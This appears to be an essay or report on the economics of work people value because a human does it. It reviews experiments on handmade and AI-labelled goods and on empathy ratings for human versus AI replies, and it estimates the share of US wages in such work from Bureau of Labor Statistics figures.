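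*ABBA Voyage*, a show that opened in London in 2022, suggests that audiences will pay a good price to see singers who aren't there. Digital versions of the four members of ABBA, modelled on their younger selves, perform beside a live band, and the show sold more than a million tickets in its first year. But the avatars reproduce the voices and movements of four particular people, and fans would probably pay far less for four invented singers with equally good songs.

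In September 2025 the producer Eline Van der Velden caused a row by presenting Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress, and saying that talent agents were interested. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was not an actor but a character generated by software trained on actors' work without their permission or pay. These objections come from competitors and concern fairness to them. No cinema audience had yet paid to see Norwood, and filmgoers, who have long paid to see animated characters, may care less than theatregoers about having a human performer.

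### Art and handicraft

Handmade goods have competed with machine-made ones for two centuries, so researchers could study the preference for human work well before generative AI. In *The Handmade Effect*, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) report four studies in which people were more attracted to products described as handmade than to products described as machine-made. They traced much of the effect to a feeling that handmade products symbolically "contain love", and they controlled for other reasons to value handmade goods.

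The appeal of handmade goods depends on why people are buying them. Fuchs and colleagues found that the handmade label raised people's intention to buy a gift for someone they loved but not for someone more distant. Buyers also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they just wanted the best-performing product. This makes it hard to put a single number on the premium for handmade mugs, since the same buyer may pay extra for a mug as a gift for someone they love and nothing extra otherwise.

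The appeal of handmade goods also varies between buyers. Researchers at QUT (2025), a university in Brisbane, asked people to imagine buying a present for a loved one and showed them all a photo of the same mug. As the researchers recount in SheThePeople's *Does 'Made With Love' Really Sell?*, one group read that the mug was handmade, another that it was machine-made, and a third read nothing about how it was made. The "handmade" label raised the price that unhurried shoppers said they would pay. Shoppers with a strong drive to get things done did not respond in the same way, and they felt more love for the mug with no label. *The negative handmade effect* (2023) reports that people who feel they lack control over their lives dislike handmade goods, though less so if they can customize the product.

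In this research "machine-made" usually means an ordinary factory product, which a human designed. AI can replace the designer too. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* describes experiments in which people valued art more when told that a human had made it. The bias persisted even when AI had only assisted a human artist. But people gave the artist in such a partnership more credit if they had first seen work that AI made alone. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers used 28 images, half lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half AI imitations of those styles. In a pretest, people generally could not tell the two apart, even when they felt sure they could.

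When people rate work labelled as human above work labelled as AI, the difference might reflect a liking for humans or a dislike of AI. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline tried to separate the two by comparing people who knew the source of a text with people who didn't. MIT Sloan reports that people thought better of the work when they knew a human was the source, but no worse of it when they knew the source was AI. This suggests a premium for human provenance more than a general prejudice against machines. The evidence is less clear in a study cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), where 565 people gave identical paintings lower ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the label said AI. Without an unlabelled version for comparison, such a result could reflect either preference.

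Christie's held its first auction devoted to AI art in early 2025, amid protests from artists about the use of their work as training data. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) gives a sale total of $728,784 and a top price of $277,200. The works came from named human artists who use AI, so the sale shows that collectors will accept AI as a medium, but not what they would pay for a picture that no human had conceived.

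Imas, who counts exclusivity among the reasons for wanting human work, has also measured how much people value exclusivity. *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports a laboratory study that offered a custom T-shirt to 118 people in groups of four, six or eight. In some sessions everyone could bid, while in others the experimenter first excluded one, two or three people at random. Each bidder wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price between $1 and $15. Anyone who had bid more than that bought the shirt at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by lying. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could bid and $5 after exclusion.

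Imas and Madarász explain this with a simple model:

bid = own value of the shirt + α × (how much more an excluded person wanted it)

α measures the pleasure of having what someone else wants and lacks. If the shirt is worth $4 to a bidder and would have been worth $10 to the person excluded, and α is 0.5, the bid is $4 + 0.5 × $6 = $7. If several people are excluded, only the one who wanted the shirt most counts, and the bidder has to estimate how much that person wanted it. The pleasure disappears if the excluded person can get a perfect substitute elsewhere.

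The shirt was the same in every session, and no one compared a human maker with a machine, so the doubling alone is evidence that people value exclusion, not that they value human work. It becomes relevant if human origin makes a thing hard to substitute. Even if a machine produced a great many copies of a painting, the owner of the original would still have something that others lacked, as long as they did not consider a copy good enough.

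Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this link by having people bid for physical art prints. They varied how much AI involvement the description stated and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made prints but 21% to the value of AI-generated ones. Suppose a human-made print with many copies is worth $10 and a comparable AI-generated print $8. As single copies they would be worth $14.40 and $9.68, so the premium for the human-made print would grow from $2 to $4.72.

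Imas has since given a different account, apparently of the same work. He told Patel that people paid real money, that they valued a single human-made print much more than a single AI one, and that producing 500 copies lowered the value of the human print but made "no difference" to the AI print. A 21% gain is consistent with "no difference" only if it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The written figures are more precise and deserve more weight than a remark in conversation, but both accounts support the safer conclusion that being unique adds more to a human-made print than to an AI one.

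His explanations differ as well. In the essay, he says AI involvement makes an object seem endlessly reproducible, whatever the stated number of copies. In the interview, he says a buyer loses a connection with the artist once 499 other people have the same print. The difference matters because a company could reassure buyers worried about reproduction by destroying the model that made the picture, but that wouldn't help buyers who wanted a connection with a person.

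### When the label does not change the price

Two experiments with real payments found no premium for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4 in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were led to believe that Brown wrote it, and half were told that ChatGPT did. The researchers stopped the story halfway and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of dull transcription they would do, to read the ending.

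Readers who believed the story was by AI rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of qualities such as authenticity and originality. But the two groups' average bids differed by only 0.2 cents, and the time they were willing to work differed by only 0.04 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers could rule out a fall in willingness to pay of more than 0.18 standard deviations. Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but the label had made almost no difference even to their bids.

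This result is a reason for caution about every study that relies on ratings or imagined purchases, but it is weaker evidence about real book buyers. Someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, but might still have refused to start a story labelled as written by AI. The bids were also private, so nobody could use them to show support for human authors. Finally, the label may have slightly changed how readers understood the story, which was about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Readers who thought AI had written it were more likely to expect the professor to give in and use AI himself.

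In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a market for simple computer games. Participants designed improved versions of plain games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent. For some games, a second AI wrote the instructions instead. Other participants could pay up to $1 to play an improved game for about a minute instead of the plain version. Across three studies with 1,025 people, buyers preferred the games that AI designed alone. In the first study, they were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for these and 37 cents for the human-designed games. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's, although the professionals had predicted that theirs would sell for 17 cents more.

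The market also allows a neat calculation of the premium. Some buyers didn't know who had designed each game, and for them the AI games' advantage reflects only how good the games were. Other buyers did know. If they valued human design for itself, the AI's advantage should have been smaller among them:

premium = AI's advantage when hidden − AI's advantage when disclosed = 6.8 cents − 6.0 cents = 0.8 cents

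The difference of 0.8 cents is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers who did not know the source could not tell, giving AI games a 59% chance of being human-designed and human games a 58% chance. Those who did know the source remembered it correctly for 93% of games, so they had not overlooked the label. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

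The result is strong evidence against a universal preference for human work, but the human contribution to these games was small. The same AI agent wrote the code for every game, whoever designed it, and amateurs contributed only instructions, which averaged 60 words. A buyer who would pay extra for a hand-thrown bowl might reasonably not care whether a person wrote those instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann expect the findings to apply to ordinary creative jobs but are less sure about markets with superstars, such as music and books. They also think a buyer who knew the designer might behave differently.

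Stakes of less than a dollar don't explain everything, because the bids for T-shirts and prints were modest too. The kind of product may explain more, since people display prints and give gifts to show they care, while a game ends within a minute and reading a story alone on a screen doesn't impress anyone else. This fits a 2021 finding by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni that people prefer human to robotic labor more strongly when they buy things for what they symbolize.

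Assumptions about quality may also explain part of the premium. Someone looking at a photo of a mug can't check the glaze, and may take "handmade" as a sign of care or "AI-made" as a sign of haste. Buyers in the game market had already tried the game, so they could learn little more about its quality from the label. The premiums in studies where people judge by a photo or a description could therefore be too high.

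### Proof of origin

Even buyers willing to pay more for human-made work will do so only if they have some way to know who made it. In a public online test that Chen and colleagues analysed, 11,123 people tried to say which of 50 pictures were by humans. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also named a favourite picture, and they judged it to be human-made 22 percentage points more often than would otherwise be expected from the picture and the person. This held equally for pictures made by AI.

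People who can't see a label tend to assume that a human made whatever they like best. Those with the lowest opinion of AI art chose fewer AI pictures as favourites, but at every level of opinion, between a third and two fifths of people picked an AI-made favourite that they believed a human had made. In a shop without reliable labels, many of them would have paid extra for a machine's work because they thought a human had made it.

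In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how this kind of uncertainty can ruin a market. Suppose readers would pay $20 for a human-written novel and $12 for an equally good one by a machine, but cannot tell which is which. If they believe that half of all novels are human-written, they will pay about $16 for any novel. Human authors who need $18 to make writing worthwhile will stop, so the human share will fall and the price will drop towards $12. Readers will still prefer human writing as much as before, but nobody will earn anything from that preference.

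Amazon's book section already has some of these features. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, any title there can come under suspicion if nobody can verify its origin, and work is penalized for seeming AI-generated only where human and AI work mix. Other people's use of AI therefore harms honest authors too. Sellers also have an incentive to make claims they can't support. The QUT researchers complain that large global retailers are hijacking the word "handmade", and PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that clothing, cookware and beauty brands now advertise their content as human-made.

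Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that as machine output becomes cheap, more of the profit will go to whoever can prove where things come from. One tool they have in mind is cryptographic provenance, which attaches a tamper-evident record to a file. Such a record could show that a photo came from a particular camera and that nobody has altered it since, but it can't show that the person who typed a novel also thought of the words.

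Older schemes avoid this problem by inspecting the work itself. Under Britain's Harris Tweed Act 1993, cloth can be sold as Harris Tweed only if islanders have woven it by hand at their homes in the Outer Hebrides. Inspectors from the Harris Tweed Authority check the cloth and stamp it with an orb. Weaving is slow, needs a loom and takes place at a known address, so cheating on a significant scale would be hard to hide.

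A concert audience needs no certificate that a human is performing, because it can see the pianist, but readers can't see who wrote a book. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, launched a "Human Authored" certificate. An author registers a book, declares that a human wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and signs a licence to use the Guild's mark. Readers can look the book up in a public database. The Guild can act against an author who lied, but it relies on the author's word and may never discover a false declaration.

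## Care, teaching and hospitality

Unlike readers, who may never find out who wrote a novel, hospital patients can see who is caring for them. It is harder to tell which parts of that care they want a person to provide. Nurses, teachers and hotel receptionists spend part of the day on tasks where only the result matters and part in moments where it may matter that a person is there, and the same wage covers both.

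### One job, many tasks

A nurse's shift might include the tasks below. The last column is a guess, because nobody has measured what patients would pay for each task.

| Task | What the patient wants | Extra value of a human at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a drug dose | The right dose | None |
| Watching a heart monitor overnight | A fast response to trouble | None |
| Washing the patient | To be clean and keep some dignity | Positive for some, negative for others |
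| Explaining tomorrow's operation | To understand it and ask questions | Small, or none |
| Sitting with the patient after bad news | Company | Large for many |

Practical tasks and conversation also overlap in care work. While a nurse changes a dressing, the patient may mention that she is afraid of going home. If a machine changes the dressing, that conversation may never start, and the hospital has to decide whether to pay someone just to talk with her. Nobody knows what the conversation is worth, because the hospital never had to pay for it separately.

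Imas's doctor, whose only remaining work is to deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, is an extreme version of this. Patients who would pay more to keep her might want her there for her knowledge. Suppose the clinic replaced her with a kind actor who had memorized the machine's findings. Patients who were happy with the actor would be paying for human company, while those who insisted on a doctor would want someone who could answer an unexpected question or take responsibility for the answer. A better machine backed by an insurer might satisfy this second group.

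In much of health care, an insurer or a government pays for treatment on the patient's behalf and may care mostly about recovery rates and cost. Patients could strongly prefer a human nurse, but if the buyer refused to pay extra for one, that preference would not show up in nurses' wages.

Schools have the same problem, since parents or taxpayers pay and children attend. They also provide several things at once. In a physics course at Harvard in 2023, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that 194 students learned more, in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class with human instructors. This would be bad news for teachers if schools sold only explanations of physics, but many learners also seem to need someone to keep them working. Excellent lectures have been free online for more than a decade, yet most people who enrol in large online courses never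 finish them.

That could be a capability gap, since a machine might learn to keep a bored 14-year-old at a desk. But pupils may also work harder for a person whose good opinion they value, and not care about disappointing software. Many parents realized when schools closed in 2020 that they also pay for supervision. The Harvard result is of little help here because the students were adults at a selective university, and the study measured what they learned over two lessons, not whom they would have paid to teach them.

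### The same message with two labels

Psychologists can come close to a matched-quality test of one part of care, the written message of support, by giving everyone text from the same source and changing only the stated author. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine such studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply labelled as written by either AI or a human. They rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Those replies also left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

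In one of the studies, participants waited 60 seconds while their supposed partner, either an AI or another participant, wrote an answer. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. With one person picked at random from each group, the one who saw the human label would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study with a newer model and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47. It was a class project without peer review, but it is a useful independent check. Average ratings were above 8 out of 10 in both groups, so people who saw the AI label still found the reply warm.

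Among participants who saw the human label, those who suspected that AI had helped with the reply found it less empathic. Zhao's smaller sample showed no clear effect of this kind. If suspicion does have this effect, human counsellors who write to clients could lose some of their advantage as AI writing tools become common, even if they never use one.

According to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, some participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply when they could have had one from AI at once. This is the closest the research comes to measuring how much people value a human reply, and such a wait is hard on someone who is upset. But if participants expected the human to write a better reply, they were waiting partly for quality rather than for human authorship itself.

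### Separating the author from the label

A study by a different team with a confusingly similar name also varied who had really written the text. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a physician and one from ChatGPT. They asked 1,454 American adults to imagine being the patient and rate a single reply. Each reply had either a true or a false label. The average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5, were as follows:

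| | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The same arithmetic that split the client's preference for a human counsellor works here, in rating points instead of dollars. With honest labels, the physician scores 0.72 points lower than the chatbot:

observed difference = difference due to the text + difference due to the label

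2.58 − 3.30 = (2.58 − 3.65) + (3.65 − 3.30)

−0.72 = −1.07 + 0.35

People gave replies extra credit for having a human author, but the effect of the chatbot's better text was three times as large. The capability gap was negative because the chatbot wrote the more comforting reply. Trust ratings followed the same pattern.

The physicians were easy to beat, though, because they were answering strangers' questions on a public forum. Assistants who didn't know that AI was involved judged the physicians' replies to be much more hurried than the chatbot's. A doctor with half an hour and a patient she has known for years would presumably do better, so the size of a capability gap depends on which human the machine is compared with.

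When answers aren't labeled as AI or human, readers usually rate AI at least as highly as professionals. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found this in seven of eight studies that measured empathy. In one of them, 64 patients who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians 2.70. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians compared advice from AI with a human expert's answers to letters in a newspaper column. They rated the AI higher for emotional empathy, 3.45 against 3.05, and the differences in scientific quality were too small to rule out chance.

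Readers don't always rate AI-written text as more empathic than a clinician's. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, 129 people read two discharge texts from an emergency eye clinic without knowing that GPT-5 had written one of them. They rated the clinician's text as more empathic, 4.30 to 3.97, even though GPT-5 is a newer model, so the result depends on the particular texts as well as on the model.

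Telling readers whether a human or an AI wrote a text can reverse which one they rate higher. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text* reports that readers scored human therapy transcripts above AI ones for empathy, factual correctness and professionalism once they knew which was which. A label doesn't change a transcript's accuracy, so if it changes the correctness score, readers are either using the source as a clue to quality or letting a general liking for humans affect every rating. Either way, the effect of a label on ratings doesn't cleanly measure how much people value a human for being human.

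These experiments also leave out much of what carers do. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review that pooled comparisons of this kind, found that all of them used text. Such comparisons can show that a chatbot writes kinder replies than a doctor, but not that it can hold a patient's hand or that the patient would want it to.

### When people choose the machine

Most of this research assigns people to a human or an AI, but people looking for comfort usually choose where to get it. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave participants that choice. Participants imagined a painful event, such as arriving at a parent's house to find that their father had died in the night. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and received a reply that actually came from that source.

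People chose the human deck 57% of the time in the first study, 58% in the second and 62% in the third. Each of these studies had between 152 and 196 participants. Yet participants rated the AI replies they received more highly than the human ones, by almost a point on a seven-point scale in the first two studies. In those studies, student research assistants wrote the human replies. In the third, the human replies came from trained crisis responders and from members of the public whose replies had already earned high ratings, and the AI's advantage shrank to about 0.2 points. In a fourth study, people described events from their own lives and chose who would answer. Wenger and colleagues report that, overall, these people also preferred humans but rated AI more highly.

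People kept choosing humans although they found the AI's replies better, but this is weaker evidence of a provenance premium than it seems. Choosing a human was free, and a 57% share could come from a preference so slight that a ten-cent charge would reverse it. With 20 choices to make, some participants probably tried both decks out of curiosity.

A quarter of participants in the first study picked AI in most rounds, as did 16% in the second and 11% in the third. Wenger and colleagues list reasons a person might prefer AI, such as that it is always available and doesn't tire of other people's troubles. Another reason is shame. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had people talk to an interviewer on a screen. Those who believed that software alone was running it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those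 who believed a person was operating it. Someone with an embarrassing symptom or a drinking problem may therefore prefer not to tell a human.

Whether people believe the listener is human may also matter less as the conversation goes on. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited equally, both emotionally and psychologically, whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI.

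Companion apps offer evidence from everyday use, but it is hard to interpret. Users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, told Zhao's team that it gave them emotional support and eased their loneliness. The team also found that people who used these companions tended to report lower well-being. The apps may do harm by displacing friends, or unhappy people may be more likely to turn to them. Either way, it is unclear whether users would pay extra for an equally patient human who was available at night, because almost none of them have been offered one.

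### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Susskind's distinction between understanding what someone feels and feeling it oneself helps explain these results. Empathy researchers usually add a third part, caring, the wish to make things better for the other person. Rubin and colleagues found that the human label mattered mainly when replies emphasized sharing the participant's feelings and caring about them. In Zhao's data, the label made only a small difference, possibly due to chance, to how well people felt understood, and a larger one to whether they thought the other party shared their feelings and cared. People seem fairly willing to believe that software understands why a bereavement hurts, but less willing to believe that it shares their grief or cares about them.

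People may prefer a human to a machine because they think the machine lacks the capability to feel, or because it is not a fellow human. Only the second reason would make the preference a provenance premium.

The case for a missing capability starts from the finding that people mark machines down most on the parts of empathy they think machines don't have. If people were loyal to human beings as such, they should place a higher value on everything humans offer, including their understanding. People also don't insist on a human when something else can feel. A widower may get more comfort from his dog than from a well-meaning neighbour, and it matters to him that the dog is pleased to see him. He would probably be upset to learn that the dog was a robot that felt nothing, but he never required it to be human. On this view, people ask for a human nurse because humans are the only available nurses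 who can feel for them.

A nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift may feel nothing for a patient and still say the right things out of professional habit. This is a problem for the argument that patients value human care because the carer shares their feelings, since few would replace her with a machine for that reason. Perhaps they don't know that she feels nothing, or perhaps it is enough for them that she could have felt something.

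The case for identity better explains the example of the tired nurse. She has one life and is spending ten minutes of it at this bedside, although she could be elsewhere. She will one day be ill and frightened too, and when she sits down, the patient has human company. A conscious machine might feel real sorrow, but if its makers had designed it to feel the same sorrow for a million patients at once, it would give up nothing to attend to this patient and wouldn't be singling her out. She wants another human to stay with her, which a machine can't do, just as a stranger can't make a family visit.

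But several of these reasons could in principle apply to a machine. If it had a limited life and attended to one person at a time, only the appeal to "her own kind" would be left. Some patients would surely still make that appeal. Others might find they had wanted a companion with something at stake, and having something at stake is a capability.

Existing experiments can't decide between the two answers, because people infer from the label "AI" both that the author isn't human and that it probably doesn't feel. A better design would add a third label, describing the author as an AI that can feel, though few participants today would believe it. If participants did believe it and the penalty disappeared, the capability answer would be right, at least for them.

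Wenger and colleagues also describe a view on which the question is irrelevant, because what matters is whether the recipient feels cared for. This view would fit an anxious patient who wants to calm down before surgery, but it fits a grieving person less well if she wants someone to actually care.

### Jobs people would keep for humans

The survey by Friis and Riley covers the same work, asking the public which jobs AI should be allowed to take. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces their abstract, reports 23,570 occupation ratings, or ten occupations per respondent and about 25 ratings per occupation. The sample matched the US census on several characteristics. With so few ratings per occupation, the level of support for automating any single job could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any job's exact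 place in it.

Respondents did not support automating about 42% of occupations, even when they imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply. The 12% that met strong moral resistance presumably fall within this group, which leaves about 30% where people were reluctant but did not find automation repugnant. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the jobs for which better technology was not enough. The reasons probably differ by job. People may like bread from a human baker, but with reactor operators it is more likely that some respondents didn't believe the survey's promise that the AI would be better, or wanted a person there in case it failed.

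Friis and Riley also measured repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86, marriage and family therapists at 5.64 and administrative law judges at 5.62. File clerks scored 2.17. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says the jobs that people most want to protect often involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. School psychology is one of the jobs where AI is capable but people object to its use on moral grounds.

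The survey supports the idea that care is special, but it doesn't show that whole jobs are. Respondents were much happier with AI as an assistant, with support of about 94% for today's technology and 96% for a better version. Someone who is appalled by a robot nursery may have no objection to software that writes the menus and watches for allergies. SUFE also reports that Riley himself warned that people may feel differently once automation is no longer hypothetical. They could become more protective when their own jobs are at risk, or less so when they compare the price of a human nanny with that of a machine. And 12% of occupations could account for much more or less than 12% of wages, depending on how many people do those jobs and what they earn.

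### The Starbucks reversal

The best-known market case comes from hospitality. Imas treats Starbucks as an early indicator because the technology to replace coffee shop workers has existed for years and the company had a strong incentive to use it. He thinks that if a chain with thin margins and a standard product goes back to hiring people, its customers must value the workers.

Speed is the most obvious rival explanation. Extra baristas make drinks faster at busy times, and customers who come back for shorter queues may not care whether people or machines shortened them. Better staffing can also mean fewer wrong orders and cleaner tables. The new seats and cups, the shorter menu and the end of extra charges for non-dairy milk in the US could also have won back Starbucks customers without any change in staff. Or the earlier automation may have been bad. If a rigid process slowed workers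 down and annoyed customers, its failure is weak evidence of how customers would respond to a machine as pleasant and quick as a good barista.

During the same turnaround, the company also brought in software to decide the order in which baristas make drinks, so it automated a task hidden from customers while adding staff in view of them. The relational theory predicts this division of labour, but the fact that people still handle a crowded counter better than machines would also explain it.

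The handwritten notes on cups are the most informative detail, because they don't make the coffee better or faster. A company could test their value by having a machine write equally charming notes in convincing handwriting at some stores, with a sign saying so. If customers returned less often to those stores, the difference would be due to a person not having written the notes. Starbucks could also compare customers who sit down with those who order on the app and barely meet a barista. If sales rose just as much among app users, human contact probably wasn't the cause. Without comparisons like these, the case shows only that a company can lose business by replacing workers badly.

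### The study that Imas says is missing

The conjoint study that Imas proposed to Patel would replace such guesses with estimates of how much people would pay to have a human do each task. For example, people would repeatedly choose between two versions of a doctor's appointment that differ in price and in whether a human or a machine does the examination, the paperwork and the conversation about the diagnosis. Everything else, including accuracy, waiting time and who pays for mistakes, would be the same.

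Each person might choose between a dozen pairs. Researchers could then fit a simple model in which every package has a score:

score = a × (human examines) + b × (human does paperwork) + c × (human gives diagnosis) − d × price

Each bracket equals 1 if a human does that task and 0 if a machine does. The researchers estimate the values of a, b, c and d that best predict people's choices, and the provenance premium for a task is its coefficient divided by d. If, for example, b is 0, c is 0.6 and d is 0.02 per dollar, patients would pay nothing extra for a human to do the paperwork and 0.6 ÷ 0.02 = $30 extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

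In the usual version of the model, the share of people who choose a package depends on how far its score exceeds the other's:

share choosing the human = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(difference in scores))

If human delivery costs $10 more, the human option scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 higher, and about 60% of people choose it. At $30 extra the scores are equal and people split evenly. At $50 extra only about 40% choose the human. A clinic could use these figures to decide whether to keep the doctor in the room, and an economist could use them to estimate how much of the doctor's pay is for human-provenance work.

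The average premium can mislead, however. If half of patients would pay $80 for a human and the other half would pay $20 to avoid one, the average premium is also $30. A clinic could then charge $50 extra for a doctor and half its patients would still choose one, more than the simple model predicts. The premium for one task may also depend on who performs the others. Patients might want to hear the diagnosis from the person who examined them, but not want a human who only reads out the result.

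The biggest difficulty is getting honest and informed answers. Many people would need more than a line of text to be convinced that the machine is as accurate. Participants should also have money at stake, since readers in Abel and Johnson's experiment said they would pay more for human writing and then did not. Researchers could promise to carry out one of each person's choices, picked at random, with real money, which is easy for coffee or a maths lesson but much harder for a cancer diagnosis.

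Patel also pointed out, and Imas agreed, that many of the automated goods people will one day be able to buy don't exist yet, so surveys can't measure how much human company people would give up to have them.

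## How much of today's work is involved

The United States is a good place to try to measure human-provenance work because it publishes detailed figures on occupations and pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), counts about 155.5 million jobs in May 2025, with average pay of $69,770 a year. Multiplying the two gives a wage bill of about $10.8 trillion, which can serve as the denominator.

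Human-provenance work could be well under 1% of this total or more than a quarter of it, depending almost entirely on how one classifies care, teaching and hospitality.

### Athletes, performers, clergy and craft artists

A narrow count includes only the jobs where the case for a human is clearest.

| Workers | Jobs | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 15,070 | $206,180 a year |
| Actors | 55,000 | $58.29 an hour |
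| Musicians and singers | 36,180 | $60.46 an hour |
| Dancers, disc jockeys and other entertainers | 32,600 | About $31 an hour |
| Clergy | 57,200 | $66,860 a year |
| Craft artists | 4,580 | $49,740 a year |

These add up to 200,630 jobs, or 0.13% of the total. Their share of wages is harder to work out because the Bureau gives only hourly pay for most performers, who generally don't work full-time all year. If they did, the whole group would earn about $20 billion, or 0.19% of all wages, so the true share on these figures must be lower.

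The survey leaves out the self-employed, who include many musicians and potters. It also probably misses many clergy, because it draws its sample from unemployment insurance records and churches are generally exempt from that insurance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) put total employment in 2025 at 170.3 million, which includes self-employment (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). To make up 1% of that total, the narrow group would have to number 1.7 million, more than eight times what the survey found, so adding the missing workers could multiply the count several times without bringing it to 1%.

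The exact boundary of the category also makes little difference. Adding the 248,950 coaches and scouts would more than double the narrow count, but the total would still be only 0.3% of jobs.

### Adding part of care, teaching and hospitality

A middle count adds the work in these fields for which there is evidence that people prefer a human. Childcare and therapy are the easiest to include. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists them, along with the clergy, as jobs where Friis and Riley's respondents rejected AI even if it was better and cheaper. The Bureau counts 518,910 childcare workers, 66,740 marriage and family therapists, and 491,930 counselors who treat addiction and mental illness. Together, these workers earn about $55 billion, or 0.5% of all wages.

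That pay includes time these workers spend on paperwork, so counting all of it errs on the high side. But the official figures exclude private households, so they omit nannies whom parents employ directly.

The jobs that could make a real difference to the total are much more common, and only part of each is plausibly human-provenance work.

| Workers | Jobs | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.8 million | $209 billion |
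| Registered nurses | 3.4 million | $343 billion |
| Home health aides, nursing assistants and similar workers | 5.8 million | $221 billion |
| Preschool and school teachers | 4.4 million | $308 billion |
| Waiters, bartenders and counter staff | 7.2 million | $256 billion |

These workers together earn $1.34 trillion, or 12.3% of all wages. Nobody knows how much of that pays for human-provenance work. The evidence is strongest for emotional support, such as sitting with a frightened patient, and much weaker for teaching. For hospitality, it rests mainly on the Starbucks reversal, which has several other possible explanations. The Bureau also groups baristas with people who serve fast food, so its statistics don't count them separately.

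The best one can do is to guess a fraction, *f*, and see how much depends on it:

middle count = 0.2% + 0.5% + *f* × 12.3%

The 0.2% is the narrow count, rounded up, and the 0.5% is childcare and therapy. The middle count is about 2% of wages if *f* is a tenth, 4% if it is a quarter (ten hours of a full-time nurse's 40-hour week), and 7% if it is a half. The fraction surely differs between jobs, and could be close to zero for a waiter, but a single number is enough to show the scale.

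Even small fractions of these jobs add up to more pay than the whole of the more obvious ones, so most human-provenance work is probably outside fields like ballet and football. If the conversations that Imas would leave to human doctors account for a tenth of physicians' pay, they are worth about $21 billion a year. That is roughly what the survey's athletes, performers, clergy and craft artists would earn altogether if they worked full-time.

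### Counting whole sectors

A broad count includes everyone in seven of the Bureau's 22 major occupational groups: education, the two healthcare groups, social service, food service, personal care, and the arts, sports and media. These groups account for 48.5 million jobs, or 31% of all jobs, and 27% of all wages. Their share of wages is lower because many of these jobs pay badly. Home health and personal care aides, for example, hold 2.8% of the country's jobs but earn 1.4% of its wages.

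The broad count includes many workers whom customers never meet, such as 477,450 dishwashers, 471,680 pharmacy technicians and 332,940 laboratory workers who run medical tests. Diners may enjoy being served by a human waiter, but they probably wouldn't pay extra for a human to wash the plates. The arts and media group also includes 283,380 public relations specialists, more than all the workers in the narrow count.

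The broad count is better understood as an upper limit for these fields than as a measure of what people want from humans today. It includes every worker in them, as if each would still be worth more than an equally good machine. Hospitals, for example, employ human nurses mostly because no machine can do the job.

### Two published figures

Trammell's and Imas's figures for the human part of the economy look very different. In his Forethought essay, Trammell puts arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1% of US GDP (slightly less than mining, at 1.2%). Wages in the sector come to less than 0.6% of GDP. Imas writes that education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services employ nearly 50 million Americans. That would be about 32% of the jobs in the employer survey, or 29% of all jobs including self-employment.

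| Count | What it includes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Athletes, performers, clergy, craft artists | 0.13% of jobs; under 0.2% of wages |
| Trammell | The arts, entertainment and recreation sector | 1.1% of GDP; wages under 0.6% of GDP |
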